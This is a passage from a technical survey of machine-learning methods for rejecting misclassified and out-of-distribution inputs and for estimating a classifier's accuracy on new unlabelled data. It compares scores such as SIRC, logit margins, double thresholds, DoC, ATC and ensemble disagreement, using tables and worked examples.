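The trade-off nearly disappeared on a 200-class version of ImageNet. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images only from 74.8% to 74.7%, but it accepted 53.6% of foreign images, more than the 51.9% accepted by the energy score without any outlier training. DUL did best on both measures, with 75.6% accuracy and 49.1% of foreign images accepted. Outlier exposure may have lowered accuracy so little only because its penalty had little effect on this harder task.

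### Do accurate classifiers detect new classes better?

There is also evidence that accuracy and detection improve together. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze and colleagues found a strong correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to detect unknown ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the correlation held across architectures and training losses.

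This result is consistent with the trade-off from outlier training, because Vaze and colleagues measured accuracy on familiar images, whereas outlier exposure reduced accuracy on shifted ones. Better features can help with both detection and generalisation, while a penalty that makes the network uncertain can still help one and hurt the other.

Later studies found that the correlation weakens among accurate models. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models and found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy and the MSP's detection AUROC at low and medium accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the AUROC varied much more and depended on the pretraining data.

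Comparing different architectures can also mix the effect of accuracy with that of size or design. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this by using the same architecture for all 56 networks. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over the whole range. A correlation of −0.08 is close to none, although they describe the pattern as a rise followed by a fall. Many of the less accurate networks had also undergone adversarial training, which protects against deliberately altered images, so the rise may partly reflect that training.

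The pattern depended on the detector. MSP's detection performance improved steeply with accuracy at first, while SCALE's declined markedly among the most accurate networks. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These methods raise accuracy but compress the features and logits, so those of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs overlap more.

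Part of the MSP's improvement comes from how the test works. Its average AUROC was 0.907 on familiar images the network had classified correctly, but only 0.677 on those it had misclassified. If both values stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% would lift the overall AUROC from 0.815 to 0.861, because the network would misclassify fewer familiar images. This can't explain the whole pattern, since both AUROCs also rose and fell with accuracy when Krumpl and colleagues averaged them over all the detectors.

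The correlation doesn't extend to every task either. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found it for classifiers that match images with text, but not clearly for object detectors. The detector that performed best on known classes was the worst at recognising unknown ones.

For networks trained with MixUp or similar methods, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics, such as nearest-neighbour distance or GRAM, because these detectors' results varied less with the training method. Otherwise, they advise developers to test the detectors on the network they plan to deploy.

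## Rejecting errors and outliers together

A deployed classifier has to reject both images that fall outside its known classes and images of known classes that it would misclassify. Using one score for both is difficult because a change that improves detection of one kind can worsen detection of the other.

### Why the two tasks conflict

An OOD detector should accept a half-hidden bear that the classifier mislabels "ape", but a user of the classifier would want it rejected along with OOD inputs such as meerkats. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied this combined task, in which a model should accept only the inputs it classifies correctly.

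In this example, a classifier labels four images from known classes, three correctly and one incorrectly, and also receives two images from outside those classes. Two scores rank the six images differently.

| Score | Order from highest to lowest | AUROC, familiar against foreign | AUROC, right against everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, right, foreign, wrong, foreign | 0.88 | 1 |
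| B | right, wrong, right, right, foreign, foreign | 1 | 0.78 |

Score B detects OOD inputs perfectly, but it ranks the wrong answer second. Score A detects them less well, but a threshold on it can accept all three right answers and nothing else.

Xia and Bouganis found the same conflict in ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The networks got 19% of familiar test images wrong. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the right answers, and the table gives the percentage of other inputs that also passed. The average covers nine foreign collections, including Near-ImageNet-200 (similar classes) and Noise (random pixels). SIRC is their own method.

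| Score | Wrong answers accepted | Foreign images accepted, average | Near-ImageNet-200 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52 | 43 | 60 | 57 |
| Energy | 70 | 35 | 69 | 29 |
| ViM | 78 | 38 | 80 | 0.3 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52 | 35 | 60 | 11 |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54 | 30 | 59 | 5 |

Energy accepted fewer foreign images than the MSP but many more wrong answers. If both mistakes are equally bad, energy is the better choice at these thresholds only when more than about 30% of all inputs are foreign.

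Xia and Bouganis attribute this to training, which pushes softmax probabilities towards the true probability of each label. These probabilities are therefore the most direct evidence of whether an answer is right. Scores based on logits or features can capture other signs that an image is out-of-distribution, but they lose some of the evidence about whether the answer is right.

### An early comparison across shifts

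Jaeger and colleagues argued more broadly against judging confidence scores by outlier detection alone. They tested 13 scores on classifiers trained on six datasets, using familiar images, corrupted images, and images of new subtypes and new classes. They compared the scores by AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its predictions. In the new-class tests, they removed familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that those errors wouldn't obscure the results for the new classes.

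These are the results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better).

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes: TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes: house numbers | 456 | 470 |

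Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. On new subtypes, its AURC was more than twice that of the MSP. No published alternative in the study beat the softmax baselines over the full range of shifts. Jaeger and colleagues say that OOD detectors have an advantage mostly on far-OOD classes, although here Mahalanobis distance also did better on CIFAR-10, their near-OOD set.

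The study also showed why accuracy and ranking need to be measured together. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class, ranked CIFAR answers with a better AUROC than the average softmax output under Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower (better) AURC on familiar CIFAR-100 images, 67.0 compared with 72.7 for ConfidNet.

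Measures of epistemic uncertainty also did not show the expected advantage on new classes. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with house numbers, mutual information had a worse AURC (453) than the mean entropy of the dropout passes (429), which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

### SIRC

SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, keeps a softmax score $S_1$ as the main signal and lets a second score $S_2$ lower it when the features look unusual:

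$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right).$$

$S_1$ can be the MSP, whose maximum is 1, or the negative entropy, whose maximum is 0. $S_2$ can be the size of the feature vector or the negative of ViM's residual. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $S_2$ on familiar data, and $b$ to one divided by that standard deviation.

For an image with an MSP of 0.9 and an average $S_2$, the exponential is only 0.05 and $C$ is −0.105. An image whose $S_2$ is three standard deviations below average needs an MSP of 0.948 to get the same score, and one that is six below needs 0.995. Above the average, $S_2$ hardly matters, so $C$ ranks ordinary images almost as the MSP does.

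SIRC works best on foreign images with strange features, such as random noise. It also limits the harm from a useless second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, for example, the residual alone accepted almost 100% of the foreign images, entropy alone accepted 17.6%, and SIRC with both accepted 18.1%. ViM, which also uses the residual, accepted 44.6%, compared with 14.2% for energy alone.

SIRC lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. The near-random SIRC results in *TRUST* therefore look even more like an implementation problem.

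The formula handles very confident mistakes poorly. If the MSP is exactly 1, the first bracket is zero and the image gets the highest possible score, however strange its features. Rounding can produce an MSP of exactly 1, as it did in Jaeger and colleagues' vision transformers.

### The plug-in rule

The plug-in rule of Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) starts from costs, as Chow's rule does. Suppose a wrong answer on a known class costs 1, accepting a foreign input costs $k$, and rejecting a familiar input costs $c$. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of familiar and foreign inputs, each weighted by how common that kind of input is. Accepting $x$ costs less on average than rejecting it if

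$$(1 - p_{\max}) + k\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} \le c.$$

Without foreign inputs, this is Chow's rule. With $k = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the model should accept an input with a top probability of 0.95 and a density ratio of 0.02, because the total, 0.07, is below $c$. If the ratio is 0.2, the total is 0.25 and the model should reject the input despite the high top probability.

The plug-in rule replaces the unknown quantities with estimates, such as the MSP for $p_{\max}$ and an OOD score for the density ratio. It suits a developer who can say how serious each kind of mistake is and knows roughly which OOD inputs to expect. Without that knowledge, the density ratio is a guess, and a poor guess can make the combined score worse than the MSP alone.

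### Margins between logits

Liang and colleagues wanted one score for all three kinds of error: wrong answers on familiar images, any answer on a new class, and wrong answers on shifted images of known classes. They proposed two scores that need only the trained classifier. The confidence margin is the difference between the two largest logits:

$$z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}.$$

The geometric margin first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector $w_j$ in the last layer, which gives the signed distance from the features $f(x)$ to the surface where the logit is zero:

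$$d_j = \frac{w_j^\top f(x) + b_j}{\lVert w_j \rVert_2}, \qquad \text{score} = d^{(1)} - d^{(2)}.$$

Temperature scaling can change the ranking by MSP, but not the ranking by either margin. As the temperature falls towards zero, the MSP ranking approaches that of the confidence margin. With two classes, MSP and the confidence margin give identical rankings, so the confidence margin wouldn't help the ape-or-bear classifier.

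The distances used in the geometric margin can rank the classes differently from the logits. If two logits are 6 and 4 and their weight vectors have lengths 3 and 1, dividing each logit by the corresponding length gives distances of 2 and 4. The classifier chooses the first class, but the margin measures how far the second class is ahead.

Liang and colleagues tested both margins on EVA, a large vision transformer with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives the average selective risk, in percent, over coverages up to 10% and over all coverages.

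| Score | Familiar: up to 10% | Familiar: all | With foreign images: up to 10% | With foreign images: all | All three kinds: up to 10% | All three kinds: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence margin | 0.16 | 2.39 | 1.04 | 11.7 | 0.34 | 5.43 |
| Geometric margin | 0.27 | 2.43 | 1.20 | 11.6 | 0.48 | 5.43 |
| MSP | 3.20 | 3.38 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 5.21 | 6.56 |
| SIRC | 2.23 | 3.36 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 4.61 | 6.52 |
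| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 4.58 | 1.18 | 10.8 | 1.24 | 7.16 |

The margins were much better at low coverage, where a cautious user would operate. The MSP did surprisingly badly even on familiar images, perhaps because it also depends on the 998 logits below the top two, which matter more when a network is underconfident.

Foreign images made up less than 2% of the test with all three kinds of image (17,256, against 950,000 corrupted images), so that test mostly measures how well methods reject errors on corrupted images. In the test without corrupted images, about a quarter of the images were foreign, and nearest-neighbour distance had the lowest risk averaged over all coverages.

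The confidence margin's advantage over the MSP also depended on the network. On wildlife photographs from both familiar and new locations, the average risk up to 10% coverage was 1.84% for the margin and 1.38% for the MSP. On product reviews from familiar and new users, it was 1.83% for the margin and 1.88% for the MSP. Margins are therefore most useful when a network's softmax ranks its answers badly, which a developer can check on labelled familiar data.

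### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio can combine any number of signals into one score. If $s$ contains all the signals for an input, the rule is to accept when

$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{right answer})}{p(s \mid \text{input to reject})} \ge \eta.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other rule based on $s$ accepts more correct answers while accepting the same share of the inputs it should reject. Heng and Soh applied the lemma to selective prediction in 2025. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Heng and Soh's scores combine logits with distance from the training data and are more robust under covariate shift.

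The following made-up percentages show how the ratio works with two signals.

| Confidence | Distance to training data | Right answers | Inputs to reject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Low | Near | 15% | 20% | 0.75 |
| High | Far | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Low | Far | 5% | 40% | 0.13 |

Accepting every high-confidence input would accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the inputs that should be rejected. A ratio threshold of 0.5 instead accepts the inputs in the first two rows, which include 85% of the right answers and 30% of the inputs that should be rejected.

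The guarantee requires the true distributions. The inputs to reject are a mixture of images the model misclassifies and foreign images, so the likelihood ratios change when the mixture changes. As with the plug-in rule, a likelihood ratio estimated for one kind of foreign input may be wrong for another.

### Two scores and two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, set separate thresholds for an OOD score $s_{\text{OOD}}$ and a confidence score $s_{\text{ID}}$. Their system accepts an input only if both scores reach their thresholds. On a plot of the two scores, the accepted region lies above and to the right of the point where the thresholds meet.

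They define two measures for such a system, where DS stands for "double scoring". Let $A$ be the number of inputs accepted, $R$ the number of accepted inputs with right answers, and $N$ the number of familiar inputs. Precision is $R/A$ and recall is $R/N$. The F1 score, which balances the two, simplifies to $2R/(A+N)$. DS-F1 is the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds:

$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\,\tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2R}{A+N}.$$

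If a test has 100 familiar inputs and the system accepts 80 inputs and answers 60 of those correctly, its F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. F1 can't reach 1 unless the classifier gets every familiar input right. At 77.3% accuracy, even scores that perfectly separate right answers from errors and outliers would give an F1 of only 0.87. F1 also falls when a test includes more foreign images, even if the system accepts the same share of them.

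DS-AURC extends AURC in the same way. Coverage $u$ here is the share of familiar inputs accepted, and the selective risk $\rho$ counts accepted foreign inputs as errors. For each coverage, the measure uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk:

$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min_{\text{pairs with coverage } u} \rho(\tau_{\text{OOD}}, \tau_{\text{ID}})\,du.$$

Li, Sha and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. They used the MSP as the confidence score and tried many OOD scores, including OpenMax, which adds a probability for an unknown class. The table gives DS-F1 multiplied by 100.

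| Score added to MSP | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.42 | 57.03 | 70.55 | 79.05 |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.67 | 58.26 | 70.55 | 79.10 |
| GRAM | 67.42 | 59.16 | 70.55 | 79.05 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.43 | 57.22 | 70.56 | 79.26 |
| OpenMax | 67.42 | 57.09 | 70.70 | 79.60 |

The second score hardly helped with near-OOD images. With far-OOD images, the best gains were 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on ImageNet, from different scores. The benefit on ImageNet was larger when measured by DS-AURC. Using Mahalanobis distance alongside the MSP lowered DS-AURC (multiplied by 1,000) from 98.1 to 77.3 on far-OOD images and from 241.4 to 226.2 on near-OOD images.

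### Do two scores always win?

Double scoring can't do worse than single scoring on these measures, as Li, Sha and colleagues' own proof shows, yet they present these results as evidence that it is consistently better. Setting either threshold low enough to accept everything leaves only the other score, so the search over threshold pairs includes every single-score system. Choosing the best pair on the test set can therefore only match or improve on those systems.

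DS-AURC can improve when the second score adds no information. Using the MSP as both scores lowered the near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 from 202.59 to 202.38, presumably because the calculation groups similar coverages and keeps the lowest risk in each group. This effect may account entirely for the smallest reported gains.

Another result suggests a problem in the calculations. An input must pass both thresholds, so swapping the scores used as $s_{\text{OOD}}$ and $s_{\text{ID}}$ shouldn't change the result. Yet DS-F1 on near-OOD images was 67.46 with ViM as the OOD score and the MSP as the confidence score, and 47.25 with the two swapped. The proof also rules out a value below the 67.42 of the MSP alone. Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that ViM is a poor confidence score, but that can't explain the difference.

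One well-designed score can match or outperform two thresholds. If the true distributions are known, no pair of thresholds on the same signals can do better than the likelihood ratio, which is a single score. The likelihood ratio can let very high confidence make up for slightly unusual features, which two separate thresholds can't do.

The single-score results test how well practical combinations approach this ideal. These are AURC values multiplied by 1,000, with no second threshold.

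| Single score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| Plug-in rule (residual) | 199.3 | 357.4 | 245.5 | 102.6 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 198.9 | 354.7 | 245.2 | 102.9 |
| SIRC (entropy and feature size) | 198.5 | 349.5 | 264.1 | 118.8 |

On CIFAR-100, the combined scores beat the MSP. For near-OOD images, the last version of SIRC had a lower AURC than the DS-AURC of the MSP paired with GRAM (201.1). On far-OOD images, the MSP paired with GRAM was much better, at 313.1. On ImageNet, all three combined scores did worse than the MSP. Xia and Bouganis found consistent gains from SIRC with convolutional networks, but those gains may not carry over to this vision transformer.

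### Training for both tasks

Li, Sha and colleagues also changed the network itself. Their training recipe, SURE+, simplifies an earlier one called SURE and minimises the sum of three classification losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RegMixup}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RegPixMix}}.$$

The first uses ordinary training images. RegMixup adds images blended with MixUp, while RegPixMix mixes an image with textures or altered copies of itself and keeps its label. The F-SAM optimiser favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. For testing, the method uses a running average of the weights and recalculates the network's normalisation statistics on the training data.

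| Network and training | Accuracy | DS-F1 with MSP only, near-OOD | DS-F1 with MSP only, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, standard | 77.32% | 67.42 | 57.03 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SURE+ | 81.66% | 70.67 | 61.35 |
| DINOv3 on ImageNet, standard | 86.89% | 75.42 | 84.38 |
| DINOv3 on ImageNet, SURE+ | 88.49% | 77.10 | 86.15 |

On CIFAR-100, the MSP of the SURE+ network did better than any pair of scores on the standard network. Part of this gain comes from higher accuracy, which raises the maximum possible F1 from 87.2 to 89.9. RegPixMix gave the largest improvement on far-OOD images, from 57.05 to 61.35. Its use of textures in training may have helped, since one of the far-OOD test sets also consists of textures.

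Adding GRAM as a second score to SURE+ raised the far-OOD result on CIFAR-100 to 64.76. But SURE+ wasn't best on every measure. For near-OOD images on ImageNet, its lowest DS-AURC was 144.7, compared with 139.8 for a network trained with PixMix, the method behind RegPixMix, and scored with Mahalanobis distance.

### Thresholds chosen in advance

A fairer test of double scoring fixes the thresholds in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues chose theirs on CIFAR-100 validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, then tested on new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. Their OOD score was ReAct, which caps unusually large activations inside the network.

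| Scores used | Thresholds from validation | F1 on validation | F1 on test | Best thresholds for test | F1 with best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.952 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 0.766 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 0.399 | 31.7 | 24.9 | 0.297 | 30.3 |
| Both (MSP, ReAct) | 0.927, 0.345 | 33.2 | 26.0 | 0.371, 0.261 | 31.9 |

Two scores still did better than one, by 1.6 points over the MSP and 1.1 over ReAct. This result isn't guaranteed by construction, so it is evidence for double scoring, though from only one network, one pair of scores and one change of foreign data.

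The choice of thresholds mattered more than the second score. With thresholds chosen on validation data, the two scores together reached an F1 of 26.0, which is 5.9 points below the best possible on the test set. ReAct alone would have reached 30.3 with the best threshold.

The best MSP threshold in the pair fell from 0.927 to 0.371 when the foreign images changed from CIFAR-10 to digits. Digits look very different from the training images, so ReAct could probably reject most of them, and a strict MSP threshold would mainly have rejected correct answers. A developer who doesn't know which foreign images will arrive can't adjust the threshold in advance. Li, Sha and colleagues suggest using generated images to simulate possible shifts when choosing thresholds, but they haven't tested this.

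Some thresholds transfer better. Ortiz asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. With up to 18 frames per video, one confidence threshold gave an error rate of about 9% at 63.7% coverage. With only six frames, the same threshold gave about the same error rate, but coverage fell to 53.7%. Ortiz considers this a failure because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 even though it had a third as many frames. But the threshold kept the error rate steady by rejecting more questions, though the evidence is limited because each condition had fewer than 200 accepted answers. Every question had a correct option, so the test doesn't show whether the threshold would reject questions without one.

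## Estimating accuracy on a new dataset without labels

A developer can also combine the scores of single inputs to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a whole dataset. For example, a hospital considering a tumour detector could run it on its own unlabelled images and estimate how many answers are right before asking pathologists to label any. This estimates how well the classifier generalises, but most versions of this method depend on the scores staying reliable on the new data.

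### Average confidence

If a model is calibrated on the new data, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Answers with confidence $p$ are then right with probability $p$, so averaging over all inputs gives

$$\Pr[\text{right}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr[\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}]\big] = \mathbb{E}[\text{confidence}].$$

Suppose a calibrated classifier labels 600 images with a confidence of 0.9 and 400 with a confidence of 0.6. It should label about 540 of the first group and 240 of the second correctly. That is 78% of all the images, which matches the classifier's average confidence of 0.78.

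An uncalibrated model's average confidence can still match its accuracy if overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others. After a shift, though, the errors are often in the same direction. For Su and colleagues' ResNet-50, average confidence would have overestimated accuracy on new subtypes by 21.6 points.

### Difference of confidences

A network that is overconfident on new data is often somewhat overconfident on familiar data too, and there a developer can measure the excess. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore use only the change in average confidence, which they call the difference of confidences (DoC). The simplest version assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does:

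$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_{\text{familiar}} - (\text{conf}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}}).$$

Rearranging the terms shows that the estimate is too high by the amount that overconfidence has grown. The same ResNet-50's confidence fell by 11.1 points, so DoC would predict an accuracy of 91.0 − 11.1 = 79.9%. That is still 19.2 points too high, because DoC corrects only for the 2.4 points of overconfidence the network already had on familiar data.

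Guillory and colleagues' preferred version uses regression to estimate how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. Fitting the regression requires labelled images from other shifts, which a developer can create by distorting familiar images. They fitted it on distorted images for 12 ImageNet networks, then predicted the networks' accuracy on naturally shifted datasets, including newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches.

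| Method | Average error on natural shifts (points) |
|---|---|
| Assuming that accuracy doesn't change | 23 |
| MMD between features, with regression | 10 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 |
| DoC without regression | 7.2 |
| DoC with regression | 5.0 |

Harikumar and Rana found that the MMD tracked accuracy when they applied it to TRUST scores. Here it measured differences between features instead, and it did no better than average confidence. Such differences can be large without affecting the answers.

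All the methods did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its creators selected to make ImageNet classifiers fail. Estimates were off by an average of 47.6 points for average confidence and 38.9 for DoC with regression. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced the DoC error to 29.3 points. DoC's estimates were also worse than those from average confidence on two of the eight artificial shifts, both kinds of blur.

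### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate a model's accuracy by counting its confident answers instead of averaging its confidence. In their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), the developer uses labelled familiar images to find the threshold at which the share of images scoring below it equals the model's error rate on those images. The share of new images scoring below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the new images.

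Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten familiar images right, and these are its scores on them and on ten new images.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| New images | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The error rate on familiar images is 20%, so two of the ten must score below the threshold, which can be set at a value such as 0.75. Four of the ten new images score below 0.75, so ATC predicts an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence predicts 78%, and DoC without regression predicts 71%.

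The two familiar images below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier got wrong. ATC only needs the numbers to balance, as one can see by splitting the estimated and true error rates into their parts:

$$\widehat{\text{error}} - \text{error} = \Pr[\text{right, below threshold}] - \Pr[\text{wrong, above threshold}].$$

ATC sets its confidence threshold so that, on familiar data, mistakes above the threshold are as common as correct answers below it. Its accuracy estimate stays correct if the two remain equally common on the new data, and is too high if mistakes above the threshold outnumber correct answers below it.

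Garg and colleagues prove that this balance holds under one kind of shift. In their model, a linear classifier uses one feature that always indicates the label and another that only tends to accompany it. A version with made-up numbers shows why the proof works. Suppose an animal's shape contributes between 1 and 9 points towards the correct label, with every value equally likely. The background adds 3 points if it matches the label and subtracts 3 if it doesn't. The classifier is right if the total is positive, and its confidence grows with the total's absolute value.

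If the background matches, the total is between 4 and 12, so the answer is always right. If it doesn't match, the total is between −2 and 6, and the answer is wrong for the quarter of images whose total is negative. A quarter of the mismatched images also have a total between −1 and 1, so the number of images below a threshold of 1 in absolute value equals the number of errors. If backgrounds match in 90% of familiar images and only 50% of new ones, the error rate rises from 2.5% to 12.5%, and so does the share of images below the threshold.

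ATC can fail if the animals themselves become harder to recognise. Suppose their shapes contribute only 1 to 3 points in the new images. With a mismatched background, the total is between −2 and 0, so every answer is wrong but only half fall below the threshold. If half the backgrounds don't match, the true error rate is 50% but ATC predicts 25%.

### Disagreement between networks

Another estimate ignores confidence and compares the answers of separately trained networks. If two networks each have an error rate of $\epsilon$, they could disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to a share of $2\epsilon$, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal observed that pairs trained on separate datasets disagree on a share close to $\epsilon$ itself. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same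 for networks trained on the same data with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. (This is a different Jiang from the one who proposed the distance-ratio trust score.)

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 networks that had different starting weights and were trained on 10,000 images had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Networks that were also trained on different images had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

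Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Take two classes and consider all the inputs for which a share $q$ of the trained networks predict class 1. If the networks are calibrated as a group, class 1 is right for a share $q$ of these inputs. A randomly chosen network can then be wrong in two ways. It can predict class 1 when class 2 is right, with probability $q(1-q)$, or class 2 when class 1 is right, with probability $(1-q)q$. Two randomly chosen networks disagree if the first predicts class 1 and the second class 2, with probability $q(1-q)$, or the reverse, with the same probability. Therefore

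$$\text{expected error} = \text{expected disagreement} = 2q(1-q).$$

If 90% of the networks answer "ape" on a group of inputs and 90% of the animals are apes, two randomly chosen networks disagree 18% of the time, and a randomly chosen network is wrong 18% of the time. The two rates are equal for every value of $q$, so they are also equal over the whole dataset. The majority vote of the ensemble would be wrong on only 10% of the inputs in the 90% example.

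Without calibration, the expected error can differ from the disagreement rate. If class 1 is right for a share $r$ of the inputs instead of $q$, the expected error is $q(1-r) + (1-q)r$, which exceeds the disagreement rate by $(q-r)(2q-1)$. Suppose that after a shift 90% of the networks still answer "ape" but only 60% of the animals are apes. The networks still disagree 18% of the time, but their error rate is now 42%.

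Disagreement still matches the error rate under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches of the same seven kinds of object and tested them on the other styles. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error rate except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

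Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular. Like average confidence, disagreement can replace labels only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking calibration requires labels, which a developer could use to measure the error rate directly. They also show that expected disagreement equals the error rate that the ensemble's average probabilities predict, so the theorem applies to any single model that outputs probabilities.

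To test whether calibration can be assumed, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity in the final version of their paper.

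The objection applies more to the explanation than to the estimate. In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off while calibration kept getting worse. Under Jiang and colleagues' theorem, this gap can be no larger than the ensemble's calibration error, but for the CIFAR-10 networks described above, that limit was three to four times the actual gap. It is also unclear why a single pair of networks is enough for the estimate, since an ensemble of two is badly calibrated.

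### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared all four methods on the same tests. The table gives the average error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data. The DoC column shows results for the version without regression, and the ATC column uses entropy as the score. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet categories into broader classes so the test can include subtypes absent from training.

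| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

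ATC was the most accurate method in every row, and its error on ImageNet was less than a point. But all the methods were much worse on new subtypes. In a separate comparison on new Living-17 subtypes, fitting a regression for DoC on familiar subtypes reduced its error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC's error there was 10.2 points without any fitting.

ATC also depends on choices that a developer can't check without labels. On corrupted ImageNet images, temperature scaling raised the entropy version's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points, although it reduced the error in most other tests.

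After a difficult shift, a small number of labels can give a more accurate estimate than any of these methods. Accuracy measured on 100 randomly chosen labelled inputs has a standard error of at most 5 points, whatever the shift. On new subtypes, that is much smaller than the label-free estimates' average errors of 11 or 18 points. Label-free estimates are more attractive if labels are very expensive or if the data change so often that labels soon go out of date.

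All these methods also assume that every input belongs to a known class. Guillory and colleagues compared datasets only on the classes they shared. If half the new images show meerkats and the model has no meerkat class, ATC will count every confident prediction of "ape" among them as correct.

### Accuracy on the line

A developer might not need any scores if accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. They varied model size, training length and the amount of training data, then plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data.

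For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after a probit transformation. This replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The line is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b.$$

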